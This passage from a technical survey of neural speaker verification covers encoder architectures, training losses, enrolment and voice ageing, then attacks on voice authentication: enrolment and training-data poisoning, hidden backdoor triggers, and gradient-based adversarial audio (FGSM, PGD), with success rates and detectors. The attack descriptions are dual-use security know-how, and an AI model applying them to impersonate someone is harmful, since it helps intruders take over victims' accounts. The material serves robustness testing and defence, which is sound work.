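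The ordinary LSTM does worse in *speaker diarization*, which works out who spoke when in a conversation. *Dissecting the Segmentation Model of End-to-End Diarization with Vector Clustering* (2025) compared three kinds of decoder and found that the LSTM did much worse than both Mamba and the Conformer, which combines attention with convolution. The gap widened on longer stretches of audio, and making the LSTM larger did not help. Mamba also compresses the past into a fixed-size state, yet it did about as well as the Conformer, which can refer back to every frame. So the LSTM's trouble with long recordings seems more likely to come from how it updates its memory, or how hard it is to train over many steps, than simply from the memory's limited size.

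There is little evidence for new LSTM or GRU encoders on very small devices. Addy and colleagues' spiking network is recurrent in a loose sense, because its units hold a charge from one step to the next. Recurrence is also still used outside the speaker encoder, as in RawNet2, a widely used detector of synthetic speech that has a GRU after its convolutional layers.

### What speaks for each choice

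For a fixed phrase on a device with little memory, an LSTM with projection is still a reasonable choice. Google's production design has about a fifth as many weights as the smallest ReDimNet2. It needs to keep only 576 numbers between frames: 128 of cell state and 64 of output for each of three layers. It can also process each frame as it arrives, so little work remains when the speaker finishes. However, the experiments supporting this choice are old and used private recordings. Nobody in this literature has compared Google's LSTM with a modern convolutional network of the same size on the same wake phrase, so a builder would have to run that comparison.

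Accuracy gives little reason to prefer either the LSTM or the GRU. The GRU has a quarter fewer weights than an LSTM of the same width and may train more smoothly, while the LSTM has a longer record in speaker verification.

For several seconds of free speech, a convolutional encoder is the natural starting point. ECAPA-TDNN, the residual networks and ReDimNet2 all have public weights and training code, and even the 12-million-weight ReDimNet2 is small by current standards. ReDimNet2 also performed fairly well outside VoxCeleb. On VOiCES, a set of distant-microphone recordings, its EER was 3.13%, compared with 5.31% for ECAPA-TDNN and 13.26% for ECAPA2, although ECAPA2 scores nearly as well as ReDimNet2 on the standard test.

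A large self-supervised model makes sense mainly when it will run on a server and there is plenty of labelled speech to fine-tune it. With VoxCeleb2 alone, W2V-BERT 2.0 had a higher EER than a ReDimNet2 model 1/48 its size. Adding the larger VoxBlink2 corpus to the training lowered W2V-BERT 2.0's EER from 0.38% to 0.14%, the lowest that Yakovlev and Okhotnikov list.

State-space layers are the option to try when speech arrives continuously and an LSTM loses accuracy over long stretches. One good speaker-verification result supports them, and it comes from clean private data. None of these accuracy figures indicates which encoder is hardest to fool, because they were all measured on normal speech, not adversarial audio.

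## Training the network and enrolling speakers

Every encoder starts with random weights, so its first embeddings contain almost nothing useful about who is speaking. Training improves the embeddings by reducing a *loss*, a number that is large when the network handles a batch of recordings badly. Each training step computes how the loss would change with each weight, then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. The choice of loss can matter as much as the choice of encoder. In one controlled comparison, described below, changing the loss reduced a single network's EER from 5.8% to 2.2%.

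### Naming the training speakers

The simplest approach treats training as closed-set identification. Engineers add a final layer with a list of weights $w_k$ and a bias $b_k$ for each training speaker. For a recording of speaker $j$ with embedding $y$, the *softmax loss* is

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(w_j \cdot y + b_j)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k \cdot y + b_k)}$$

The fraction is the probability the network assigns to the right speaker. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3. After training, engineers discard the extra layer and keep the embedding.

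The extra layer grows with the number of training speakers. Heigold and colleagues used 80,000 speakers and 504-unit layers, so it would need about 40 million weights, compared with 1.1 million in their LSTM. They reduced the computation by comparing the right speaker with only a sample of the wrong ones at each step. Each training speaker also needs enough recordings to fit that speaker's weights.

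A more basic problem is that a verifier compares a cosine with one threshold for all speakers, but the softmax loss does not train the network to put different speakers' scores on a common scale. Engineers can correct for this after training with *score normalisation*, which also scores the new recording against a set of other speakers and uses the average and spread of those scores to rescale the original score. On the larger "Ok Google" training set, normalisation cut the EER of a softmax-trained feedforward network from 2.69% to 2.08%.

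### Rehearsing the verification decision

Heigold and colleagues' own loss makes each training step a small rehearsal of enrolment and test. The system takes one recording to be tested and a few recordings of a claimed speaker, averages the latter into a voiceprint, and computes the cosine $S$ between the two. It then turns the cosine into a probability of acceptance:

$$p = \sigma(wS + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(wS+b)}}$$

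The loss is $-\log p$ if the speaker is the same and $-\log(1-p)$ if not. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ along with the network, so the system learns the embedding and a threshold together. The threshold is $S = -b/w$, where $p$ is one half. Wan and colleagues later called this the *tuple-based end-to-end loss*, where a tuple is the test recording and its enrolment recordings.

With this loss, the same feedforward network had an EER of 2.04%, and normalisation didn't lower it. The softmax network had practically the same EER after normalisation, 2.08%, so at that scale the gain was mostly simplicity. On the smaller training set, softmax with normalisation was clearly better, at 2.28% against 2.85%. Training worked best when it resembled real use, in which users had enrolled with six recordings on average. Building each training voiceprint from about five recordings gave an EER of 2.04%, compared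 with 2.25% for a single recording.

Anyone implementing this loss from the paper by Wan and colleagues should be careful, because the formula printed there is

$$\delta\,\sigma(s) + (1-\delta)\,(1-\sigma(s))$$

where $s = wS + b$, and $\delta$ is 1 if the speakers match and 0 if they don't. This is the probability of the correct decision, so it is a quantity to maximise. A program that minimised it would train the network to accept strangers and reject the genuine speaker. The project page acknowledges a typo in the equation.

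Training with the tuple loss is slow because each tuple yields only one comparison. Most of those comparisons are easy, since two people picked at random seldom sound alike.

### Comparing three recordings at a time

The *triplet loss*, which Li and colleagues used for Baidu's Deep Speaker, concentrates on the difficult cases. A triplet contains an anchor recording, another recording of the same person (the positive) and a recording of somebody else (the negative). If the anchor's cosine is $s_{ap}$ with the positive and $s_{an}$ with the negative, the loss is

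$$L = \max(0,\; s_{an} - s_{ap} + \alpha)$$

with a margin $\alpha$ of 0.1. If the positive scores 0.8 and the negative 0.5, the loss is zero and the network learns nothing from the triplet. A negative at 0.75 gives a loss of 0.05.

Training therefore depends on finding hard negatives, which become rarer as the network improves. When Baidu's Deep Speaker searched for them only among the recordings on one graphics processor, it found a hard one 29% of the time. Searching across 16 processors raised this to 51% and took 15% longer. Hard triplets can also make an untrained network converge on a poor solution, so Deep Speaker's training began with ten passes of softmax. The GRU's EER was 2.77% with both stages and 3.23% with triplets alone.

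The triplet loss also does not enforce a common threshold across speakers. Suppose Ana's recordings score 0.9 against each other and 0.7 against a stranger's, while Ben's score 0.6 against each other and 0.4 against a stranger's. Both triplets have zero loss, but a threshold low enough to accept Ben at 0.6 also accepts the stranger who scores 0.7 against Ana.

### The generalized end-to-end loss

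Wan and colleagues' *generalized end-to-end loss*, or GE2E, makes many comparisons at once. A batch contains $N$ speakers with $M$ recordings each. The system computes all $N \times M$ embeddings, averages each speaker's embeddings into a *centroid* $c_k$, and scores every embedding $e$ against every centroid:

$$S_k = w\cos(e, c_k) + b$$

With 64 speakers and 10 recordings each, 640 embeddings give 40,960 scores. The loss for a recording of speaker $j$ has two versions:

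$$L_{\text{softmax}} = -S_j + \log\sum_k \exp(S_k)$$

$$L_{\text{contrast}} = 1 - \sigma(S_j) + \max_{k \ne j}\,\sigma(S_k)$$

The softmax version resembles the loss over training speakers, but its classes are the speaker centroids in the batch, so no layer grows with the training set. The contrast version uses only the speaker's own centroid and the most similar centroid from another speaker.

Suppose a batch has three speakers, $w$ is 10 and $b$ is −5, the initial values Wan and colleagues used. A recording has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its own speaker's centroid and 0.5 and 0.2 with the other two. Its scores are 3, 0 and −3. The softmax loss is $-3 + \log(e^3 + e^0 + e^{-3})$, or about 0.05. The contrast loss is $1 - 0.953 + 0.5$, or about 0.55.

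The two totals are on different scales, so the useful comparison is how quickly each loss changes with each score, since this rate determines how strongly a training step adjusts that score.

| Centroid | Cosine | Score | Push from softmax loss | Push from contrast loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker's own | 0.8 | 3 | 0.050 | 0.045 |
| Nearest other speaker | 0.5 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.250 |
| The third speaker | 0.2 | −3 | 0.002 | 0 |

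The contrast loss pushes the recording away from the nearest wrong centroid about five times as hard as the softmax loss does. A score of 0 means a probability of one half, so a verifier with its threshold at 0.5 could as easily accept this impostor as reject them. The softmax loss barely adjusts the recording further, because the right centroid already scores well above the others. It depends only on the differences between scores, so $b$ cancels out. The softmax loss therefore mainly trains the ranking of speakers, while the contrast loss also trains where their scores fall relative to a threshold.

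In Google's experiments, the contrast version worked better for the fixed phrase and the softmax version worked slightly better for free speech, but Wan and colleagues do not explain why.

When the system compares a recording with the centroid of its own speaker, it leaves that recording out of the centroid so that the recording isn't compared partly with itself. For example, if a speaker had two recordings whose embeddings had nothing in common (a cosine of 0), each would still have a cosine of 0.71 with their average. Leaving the recording out gives the true value of 0. Wan and colleagues found that this made training more stable and helped avoid trivial solutions.

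"Generalized End-to-End Loss for Speaker Verification" estimates that one GE2E step is equivalent to at least $2(N-1)$ tuple steps for each recording, where $N$ is the number of speakers, or 126 with 64 speakers. The measured saving was much smaller. Training took about 60% less time for the fixed phrase and was about three times as fast for free speech. Presumably, most of the extra comparisons are easy and add little to training.

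### Results with GE2E

Google's free-speech network had three LSTM layers of 768 units, each with a projection to 256 numbers. It trained on about 36 million recordings from 18,000 speakers, in batches of 64 speakers with 10 recordings each. On 1,000 other speakers, who had enrolled with about six recordings on average, its EER was 3.55% with the GE2E loss, compared with 4.13% with the tuple loss and 4.06% with softmax over the training speakers. For the fixed phrase, GE2E lowered the small production network's EER from 3.55% to 3.10%.

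These gains of roughly an eighth are useful, but they come from Google's private data. *An Empirical Study on Text-Independent Speaker Verification based on the GE2E Method* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2020) repeated the free-speech design on public audiobook recordings, with only 921 training speakers and batches of 16 speakers with five recordings each. On 40 new readers, the EER was 3.92% with two enrolment recordings, against 17–19% for i-vector systems. A threshold of 0.42, chosen on a different group of readers, carried over well, with a false acceptance rate of 3.68% and a false rejection rate of 4.03%. The EER was 6.32% for recordings of up to four seconds and 3.51% for longer ones.

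The replication shows that the method works without Google's data, at least for people reading aloud. It doesn't show that GE2E beats other ways of training a neural network, because it compared GE2E only with the i-vector. *In defence of metric learning for speaker recognition* (Chung, Huh and colleagues, 2020) tests this better. It used more than 20,000 hours of processor time to train the same convolutional networks with different losses on VoxCeleb2, and ran each experiment three times. Here are the results for a 34-layer residual network.

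| Loss | EER |
|---|---|
| Softmax | 5.82% |
| Triplet, best setting | 2.53% |
| GE2E, 3 recordings per speaker | 2.52% |
| GE2E, 10 recordings per speaker | 3.68% |
| Softmax with an angular margin, best setting | 2.36% |
| Angular prototypical, 2 recordings per speaker | 2.21% |

The *margin* losses repair plain softmax in a simple way. They score a recording by its cosine with each training speaker's weights, and make the right speaker win by a set distance. In the additive version the loss is

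$$L = -\log\frac{e^{s(\cos\theta_j - m)}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_j - m)} + \sum_{k\ne j} e^{s\cos\theta_k}}$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the embedding and speaker $k$'s weights, $s$ is a fixed scale such as 30 and $m$ a margin such as 0.2. A recording at a cosine of 0.8 to the right speaker counts as if it were at 0.6, so training goes on pulling it closer. The angular version adds the margin to the angle instead. These losses need careful tuning. With an angular margin of 0.3 from the start, the residual network's EER was 10.55%, but it was 2.39% when training began with a margin of 0.1 and raised it later.

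The *angular prototypical* loss is closely related to GE2E. It holds out one recording of each speaker and compares it with centroids made from the rest, so every centroid comes from the same number of recordings.

Training GE2E with ten recordings per speaker, as Google did, worked much worse here than using two or three. One likely reason is that a processor's memory limits the size of a batch, so more recordings per speaker leave room for fewer speakers, and similar voices appear together less often. *End-to-end losses based on speaker basis vectors and all-speaker hard negative mining* (2019) makes the related objection that GE2E looks for hard negatives only within the batch, which may contain too small a share of all the speakers. When a batch contains 64 of Google's 18,000 speakers, the speaker who sounds most like a given member of the batch is also in it about 0.35% of the time.

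The differences among the tuned losses are small, and the experiment used no recurrent network. Someone building a system now could reasonably choose a margin or prototypical loss, and keep GE2E for an LSTM modelled on Google's. Researchers still use GE2E as a reference, and *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* (2026) includes it among its seven training losses. Encoders trained with GE2E are also used in voice cloning.

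### Training on unequal sources

Google wanted one network for both "OK Google" and "Hey Google", but most of its recordings contained only "OK Google". It had about 150 million of these from 630,000 speakers, and a smaller collection with both phrases that held only 1.2 million recordings from 18,000 speakers. If the system pooled the data and drew speakers at random, on average fewer than two of the 64 speakers in a batch would come from the smaller collection.

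Wan and colleagues' remedy, *MultiReader*, takes a separate batch from each source at every step and adds up the losses with chosen weights:

$$L = \sum_k \alpha_k L(D_k)$$

where $D_k$ is a source and $\alpha_k$ its weight. The small collection then influences every step, and the large one keeps the network from fitting the small one too closely.

| EER by training method | "OK" for both | "Hey" for both | Enrol with "OK", test with "Hey" | Enrol with "Hey", test with "OK" |
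|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 1.16% | 1.69% | 4.47% | 3.30% |
| MultiReader | 0.82% | 1.15% | 2.99% | 2.30% |

The improvement is about 30% in every column, more than GE2E achieved over the tuple loss. The table also shows that, even with MultiReader, enrolling with one phrase and testing with the other roughly doubles or triples the error, so a product that accepts both phrases should probably enrol speakers with both.

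### How much speech to enrol

Enrolment needs no further training, but it affects accuracy about as much as changing the network does. Li and colleagues varied the number of recordings used to make each voiceprint with Deep Speaker's GRU.

| Enrolment recordings | EER | Correct identification among 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.77% | 89.50% |
| 2 | 1.70% | 94.64% |
| 3 | 1.56% | 96.47% |
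| 5 | 1.37% | 97.07% |

Enrolling a speaker with five recordings instead of one halved the EER, and about three quarters of that gain came from the second recording. Averaging helps because each recording combines the person's usual voice with chance variations, such as the choice of words, the distance from the microphone and passing noise, which partly cancel out. In Tayebi Arasteh's replication, going from two recordings to 15 cut the EER from 3.92% to 2.01% on clean speech, but on a noisier set the EER levelled off at about 2.3%.

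Averaging can't remove anything that all the recordings share. Five phrases spoken in a row into one phone are all affected by the same room, microphone and any cold the speaker has. Recording two or three phrases in one sitting and another on a different day would probably make a better voiceprint than recording five in one sitting, although neither experiment tested this.

### When the voice moves away from the voiceprint

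Errors rise as the enrolment gets older. With Deep Speaker's GRU, the EER was 2.63% when enrolment and test were less than a week apart, 3.33% between a week and a month, and 3.42% between one and three months. Changes of phone, surroundings and health are more likely explanations than ageing, since few voices age noticeably in three months.

Measuring the effect of ageing requires recordings made over many years. For *VoxAging*, Ai, Bao and colleagues (2025) collected weekly online videos of 293 people, with some people's videos spanning 17 years, and tested seven public speaker models. For English speakers, the model that did best on the standard VoxCeleb test had an EER of 2.89% within a year of enrolment and 3.87% after ten years. For Mandarin speakers, its EER rose from 10.52% to 13.72% in only four years. Over ten years, EER rose by 2.6 percentage points for women and 0.55 for men.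 The increase was largest for people in their forties and smallest for those over 60, but that group had only ten people.

In *VoxKnesset* (2026), a collection of Hebrew parliamentary speeches, the EER rose more steeply, more than doubling over 15 years for even the strongest model. Parliament's recording equipment probably changed over that time too, and in this dataset its effect can't be separated from that of the speakers' ageing.

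The EER understates how much ageing affects a product, because it is calculated with a new threshold each year. Ai and colleagues cite earlier work in which genuine speakers' scores fell over the years while impostors' scores stayed the same. With a fixed threshold, almost all the errors caused by ageing are therefore false rejections. In a sample of ten English speakers, the average similarity to the enrolled voice fell below 0.5 after about ten years.

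The obvious way to keep a voiceprint current is to ask people to enrol again every few years. A system could also update the voiceprint from recordings it has accepted, so that users don't have to re-enrol. But if it accepts an impostor once, the impostor's recording contributes to the voiceprint and makes the next attempt easier.

### An intruder in the enrolment

Li, Baird and Lin (2022), in *Defend Data Poisoning Attacks on Voice Authentication*, tested an attack that corrupts enrolment directly, using two convolutional networks, one of them Deep Speaker's. The attacker replaced five of each simulated user's ten enrolment recordings with recordings of the attacker's own voice. The attacker could then log in to 88.0% of victims' accounts when Deep Speaker's network was tested on audiobook speech, and 99.7% when the other network was tested on VoxCeleb.

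Geometry explains such high figures. If two people's embeddings are unrelated, with a cosine of 0, an equal mixture has a cosine of 0.71 to each of them. That would pass the threshold of 0.62 from Ana's example, and the victim would usually still get in and notice nothing. The attacker's cosine falls sharply with a smaller share of the recordings, to 0.45 with one recording out of three and 0.11 with one out of ten.

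The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the neural network, but has to intercept the victim's enrolment, for example through a compromised home router. Kamel and colleagues consider the scenario unrealistic, partly because commercial systems usually enrol one to three recordings instead of ten. But using fewer recordings doesn't make the mixture less dangerous. The protection comes from the difficulty of getting access to the enrolment, which varies, since a relative who helps set up a phone may not need to compromise a router.

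Li, Baird and Lin built a detector called *Guardian*, a small convolutional network that processes two embeddings from the same account together. It does this for ten pairs and compares the results with those of known accounts. With 5% of accounts under attack, it caught 95.2% of them and wrongly flagged 5.7% of normal ones. On the noisier VoxCeleb speech, it caught 83.1% and wrongly flagged 13.5%. If only one enrolment in a thousand were corrupt, the 5.7% rate would produce about 57 false alarms for each real case, so a flag should lead to a repeat enrolment rather than an accusation.

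Standard classifiers did little better than guessing, but they received the embeddings one at a time. A single embedding of an intruder's natural voice looks normal, and only its mismatch with the other recordings reveals the attack. Guardian itself caught only 35% of the attacks when it received single embeddings.

A much simpler check for that mismatch averages the cosines between all pairs of enrolment recordings. Ten recordings give 45 pairs. If recordings of one person typically score 0.8 and recordings of different people 0.2, a normal account averages 0.8, and an account with five recordings from each of two people averages 0.47. Li, Baird and Lin set such a check to pass 95% of normal accounts, and found that Guardian caught 27% of the attackers who passed it. They don't report how many attackers the simple check had already stopped, which a builder would need to know before adding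 a second network. The check takes almost no compute, so it makes sense to run it at every enrolment.

### Mislabelled training speech

The same experiments also tested corrupting the training data by labelling the attacker's recordings with the names of 5% or 10% of the training speakers. This was meant to teach the network that the attacker sounds like many people. Combined with the corrupt enrolment, it raised the attack's success rate against Deep Speaker on audiobook speech from 88.0% to 89.5% with 5% of speakers and 93.2% with 10%. Against the other network, it lowered the rate from 88.5% to 88.0% and 79.5%, respectively. Most of the attack's success therefore came from the corrupt enrolment, and an attacker who could reach only the training data would have succeeded much less often than the combined attack did.

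Wrong labels also occur by accident in any large collection, and they affect the two versions of GE2E differently. Suppose a recording of Ben is labelled as Ana's, with a cosine of 0.1 to her centroid and 0.8 to his. With the scale and offset used earlier, its softmax loss is about 7, well over a hundred times that of the correctly labelled example, so training pushes the network strongly to fit the mistake. The contrast loss is 1.93, close to its upper limit of 2, and its gradient with respect to each score is small. Bad labels should therefore do less harm to the contrast version, but the poisoning experiments didn't compare the two.

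Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the tampering. Deep Speaker's accuracy was 98.5% with clean data and 98.2% with 5% of the training accounts poisoned. A better check compares each training recording with the others under the same name, using a network trained on data from elsewhere, since a poisoned network may already place the attacker close to the victims. Kamel and colleagues note that audits of this kind often catch wrong labels. They are less useful against *clean-label* poisoning, where the attacker slightly alters the sound but keeps the correct name.

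### Hidden triggers

A *backdoor* is a response that an attacker plants during training and later sets off with a particular sound, the *trigger*. Otherwise the network behaves normally. In identification, the attacker can add the trigger to some training recordings and relabel them with the target's name. Verification is harder to attack this way because the enrolled target usually isn't among the training speakers.

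Zhai, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification*, got around this by targeting regions of the embedding space. They sorted the training speakers into 20 groups of similar voices and added a different faint tone to 15% of the recordings in each group. The trained network then tended to place each tone near its group. An attacker who knows nothing about the enrolled person plays all 20 tones in turn, and succeeds if any one is embedded close enough to that person's voiceprint.

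Among the networks was an LSTM trained with GE2E, which makes this the most direct evidence on the kind of system described here.

| Training data | EER, clean | EER, poisoned | Triggers succeed, clean | Triggers succeed, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT, read sentences | 4.3% | 5.3% | 2.5% | 63.5% |
| VoxCeleb, 500 speakers | 12.0% | 13.0% | 4.0% | 52.0% |

The equal error rate (EER) rose by only one percentage point, which a developer could attribute to chance. Using a single trigger for all speakers worked much worse. It never succeeded on TIMIT. On VoxCeleb it succeeded 99.5% of the time but raised the EER to 21.1%, because the network had largely stopped distinguishing between speakers.

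The attack assumes that someone can alter the whole training set, and 20 attempts are counted as one. The training sets were also small, and a verifier with a 12% EER is weak and accepts a wide region around each voiceprint. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (Fortier, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the grouping method did not succeed on VoxCeleb2, which has 5,994 training speakers.

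Their own triggers were ordinary clicks, such as those of a pen or keyboard, and their network was ECAPA-TDNN. In closed-set identification, poisoning only 0.85% of the training segments let one click make the network identify the chosen speaker 97.5% of the time. Accuracy on normal recordings fell only from 92.17% to 92.14%. With 50 clicks for 50 targets, the attack succeeded about 66% of the time on average.

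When Fortier and colleagues used a poisoned network with 20 targets for verification, most attack success rates fell below 20%. Rates exceeded 90% for several victims whose voices closely matched a training speaker's (cosine similarity above 0.80), but such matches were rare. For most enrolled people, similarity to the nearest training speaker was only 0.50 to 0.70. Backdoors are therefore a serious concern when a system identifies people from its own training set, but less of a concern when a verifier enrols new users.

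Kamel and colleagues survey other triggers, ranging from emotional speech to tones between 18 and 22 kHz, with reported success rates of 95% and above. A system that properly converts all audio to 16,000 measurements a second defeats the high tones, because the conversion removes everything above 8 kHz. Clicks and faint tones in the normal speech range pass through it. A limit of a few failed attempts would remove much of the advantage of having 20 triggers in Zhai and colleagues' method. A builder who downloads a trained network has no training recordings to inspect. The figure most likely to come with the download is the EER on clean speech, and a good EER is almost no evidence that the network is free of triggers.

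## Testing against small changes computed from the model

An attacker who can't reach the training data or the enrolment can still alter the recording that the system scores. In a white-box test, the tester plays this attacker, uses the network's weights to find a small harmful change, and counts how often the decision flips. Production systems rarely expose their weights, as Kamel and colleagues point out, so such tests mainly indicate the most damage a change of a given size could do. A poor search misses harmful changes and makes the system look more robust than it is.

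### How thousands of tiny changes add up

Let $x$ be the list of numbers the attacker can alter and $\delta$ the list of changes. The attacker tries to solve

$$\max_{\delta}\ \ell(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i$$

where the loss $\ell$ is large when the system's answer is wrong. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, while the attack leaves the weights alone and changes the recording to raise it. For an impostor who claims to be Ana, a higher loss means a higher score against Ana's voiceprint. For Ana herself, it means a lower one.

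The limit $\varepsilon$ is meant to keep the change too small to hear. On audio scaled to run from −1 to 1, a common choice is 0.002, which is about 66 of the 32,768 levels that 16-bit audio has on either side of zero. This is a crude measure of audibility, because people hear a faint hiss more easily in a pause than under a loud vowel.

A deep network's loss is too complicated to maximise exactly, but for small changes a straight line approximates it well. If $g_i$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the input $x_i$, then

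$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Each input has its own term in the sum, so the attacker can choose each change separately. The largest value that $g_i\delta_i$ can take within the limit is $\varepsilon|g_i|$, which the attacker gets by moving $x_i$ the full distance in the direction of $g_i$:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g)$$

This is the *fast gradient sign method*, or FGSM, which researchers first used on images. It raises the loss by about $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$.

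Suppose a recording has 100 frames of 65 features each, or 6,500 values. An impostor scores 0.41 against Ana's voiceprint, below the acceptance threshold of 0.62. Raising any single value by 1 would move the score by 0.0002, up for some values and down for others. If each value can change by at most 0.2, changing one value moves the score by at most 0.00004. But if all 6,500 values change by 0.2 in the direction that raises the score, it rises by 0.26 to 0.67, and the system accepts the impostor.

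Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because about half the shifts help the impostor and half hurt. Their typical total is $\sqrt{6500}\approx 81$ times a single shift, or about 0.003. A network can therefore cope well with ordinary noise and still fail against an adversarial perturbation that is no louder.

Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change inside a network, which Gong and Poellabauer (2017) call the accumulation effect in *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*. If a unit has $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, changing each input by $\varepsilon$ can change the unit's total by $\varepsilon m n$. Six seconds of sound at 16,000 measurements a second gives 96,000 inputs. The change probably grows more slowly with $n$ than the formula suggests, since engineers usually start networks with smaller weights when there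 are more inputs.

### Repeating the step

The straight line is accurate only near the original recording, so one large step often goes wrong. *Projected gradient descent*, or PGD, takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_{k+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{\varepsilon}\big(x_k + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla \ell(x_k))\big)$$

The clipping operation moves any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to the limit.

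In *AS2T*, a later paper from the group behind *Who is Real Bob?*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) compared the two methods on an ECAPA-TDNN verifier with a limit of 0.002. They changed the audio samples themselves and fed the resulting files straight to the model.

| Attack | Most that any sample can change | Impostors accepted | Genuine speakers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 0.002 | 0.002 | 56.9% | 68.7% |
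| Two steps of 0.0004 | 0.0008 | 99.1% | 95.2% |
| Three steps of 0.0004 | 0.0012 | 100% | 100% |

An attack using two small steps worked far better than one using a single step that changed the samples two and a half times as much, so resistance to FGSM, a single-step attack, is only weak evidence that a system is robust.

The loss must also match the attacker's goal. To pass as Ana in open-set identification, an attacker must raise her score above the threshold and above every other enrolled person's score. With a one-step attack, strangers passed as a randomly chosen member 34.3% of the time, but as the member they least resembled only 2.2% of the time. After five steps, both figures were 99.9%. An attack meant to make the system name a different member can fail if the loss only lowers the enrolled speaker's own score. When Chen and colleagues used such a loss, the system rejected the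 speaker nearly every time and almost never gave another member's name.

Another method, by Carlini and Wagner, searches for the quietest change that succeeds instead of the most harmful change within a limit. On closed-set identification, it made the ECAPA-TDNN model name a randomly chosen wrong speaker every time, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 47 decibels, which means the speech had about 50,000 times the power of the perturbation. According to Kamel and colleagues, *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020) also found that this method gave the quietest perturbations.

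### Following the gradient back through the LSTM

A recurrent network uses the same weights at every frame, which makes the gradient slightly harder to picture but no harder to compute. The program runs the network forward and stores all its gate and memory values. It then unrolls the loop into a long network with a layer for each frame, and works backwards from the loss through the score and the embedding to the last frame.

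If $s_t$ stands for everything the LSTM carries forward at frame $t$ (its output $h_t$ and its cell state $c_t$), and the system uses only the last frame's output, the gradient for that frame's input is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_T}\;\frac{\partial s_T}{\partial s_{T-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial s_t}\;\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial x_t}$$

*Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) used this unrolling to attack recurrent networks, including classifiers and models that produce sequences.

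The middle product makes recurrent networks hard to train. Along the direct path through the cell state, every factor is a forget gate value, so the gradient shrinks going backward at the same rate as stored content fades going forward.

Near-zero gradients can weaken the attack. Gong and Poellabauer computed gradients for six-second recordings through a network with one LSTM layer of 64 units. The gradient was close to zero for the first 60,000 of the 96,000 samples, so it was useful for perturbing only about the last two seconds. They instead computed the perturbation on a convolutional network that shared the LSTM network's first layers, then applied it to the LSTM network.

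A tiny gradient for the early speech may mean that the LSTM's output barely depends on it, in which case changing it is harmless. Or the loss may be flat only near this recording, and a somewhat larger change would still cause an error. A tester can check by also trying perturbations computed on a different network. If these fool the LSTM more often than perturbations computed from its own weights, the white-box test was too weak.

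The problem should be smaller in most of the recurrent verifiers described earlier. A wake phrase lasts only about 80 frames, and Google's text-independent system processes windows of 160. In Deep Speaker, averaging the outputs gives every frame a direct path to the embedding, so its gradient doesn't have to propagate back from the last frame.

### The first attack on an LSTM verifier

In *Fooling End-to-End Speaker Verification with Adversarial Examples*, Kreuk, Adi and colleagues (2018) attacked the design of Heigold and colleagues, which compares LSTM embeddings by cosine similarity and converts the result to a probability of acceptance. Kreuk and colleagues knew of no earlier adversarial attack on speaker verification.

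They trained the design on two speech collections, YOHO and NTIMIT. YOHO contains recordings of people reading number combinations, and each trial had ten enrolment recordings. NTIMIT contains read sentences sent over telephone lines. It has only ten recordings per speaker, so each trial used four for enrolment. The paper calls the system text-dependent, but neither collection repeats one fixed phrase as "Ok Google" data does.

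For each collection, Kreuk and colleagues trained one model on 65 mel-band features per frame and another on mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which summarise the overall shape of the same spectrum. They then applied FGSM to the test recording's features and left the enrolment unchanged. The limit on the change was between 0.2 and 0.3, in the units of the features.

| Speech and features | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, attacked | False positives, original | False positives, attacked |
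|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOHO, mel bands | 85.50% | 37.50% | 1.46% | 69.76% |
| YOHO, MFCC | 87.50% | 25.75% | 4.88% | 94.63% |
| NTIMIT, mel bands | 84.26% | 24.40% | 10.98% | 79.19% |
| NTIMIT, MFCC | 82.14% | 10.20% | 1.73% | 82.08% |

The false positive rate, also called the false acceptance rate, matters most for security. On YOHO, it rose from 4.88% to 94.63% for the model using MFCCs. Kamel and colleagues' survey pairs this rise with a fall in accuracy from 85.5% to 37.5%, but the accuracy figures come from a different model, which used mel bands.

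Accuracy fell below chance (50%) because the attack pushed impostors towards acceptance and genuine speakers towards rejection. The YOHO percentages are consistent with a test of 400 trials, 205 by impostors and 195 by genuine speakers. If those counts are right, the attack raised the number of impostors the MFCC model accepted from 10 to 194, and the number of genuine speakers it rejected from 40 to 103.

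Those 40 refusals also show that the verifier was weak before any attack, since it rejected about a fifth of genuine speakers. Kreuk and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to limited training data, since YOHO has about 15.6 hours of speech, compared with 333 hours in the "Ok Google" collection. The experiment therefore can't show how much the attack would reduce a well-trained LSTM's accuracy.

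The MFCC models lost more accuracy on both collections, but the table does not show that MFCCs are the riskier choice. The two kinds of feature have different scales, so a limit of 0.25 may be a small change to one and a large change to the other.

### Features are not sound

The figures in the table come from changing the features inside the system. An attacker who can only supply audio has less freedom, because the frames overlap. Each frame covered 64 milliseconds and a new one began every 4 milliseconds, so any moment of sound fell within 16 frames. If changes are computed separately for each frame, usually no single waveform can produce them all.

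Kreuk and colleagues rebuilt waveforms from the altered mel-band features and ran a listening test with 50 pairs of recordings, each an original and its attacked version. Eight people listened to each pair, then heard one of the two again and chose which it was. They were right 54% of the time. With 400 independent guesses, chance alone would give a result at least that good about 6% of the time, so the listeners may have heard a slight difference or none.

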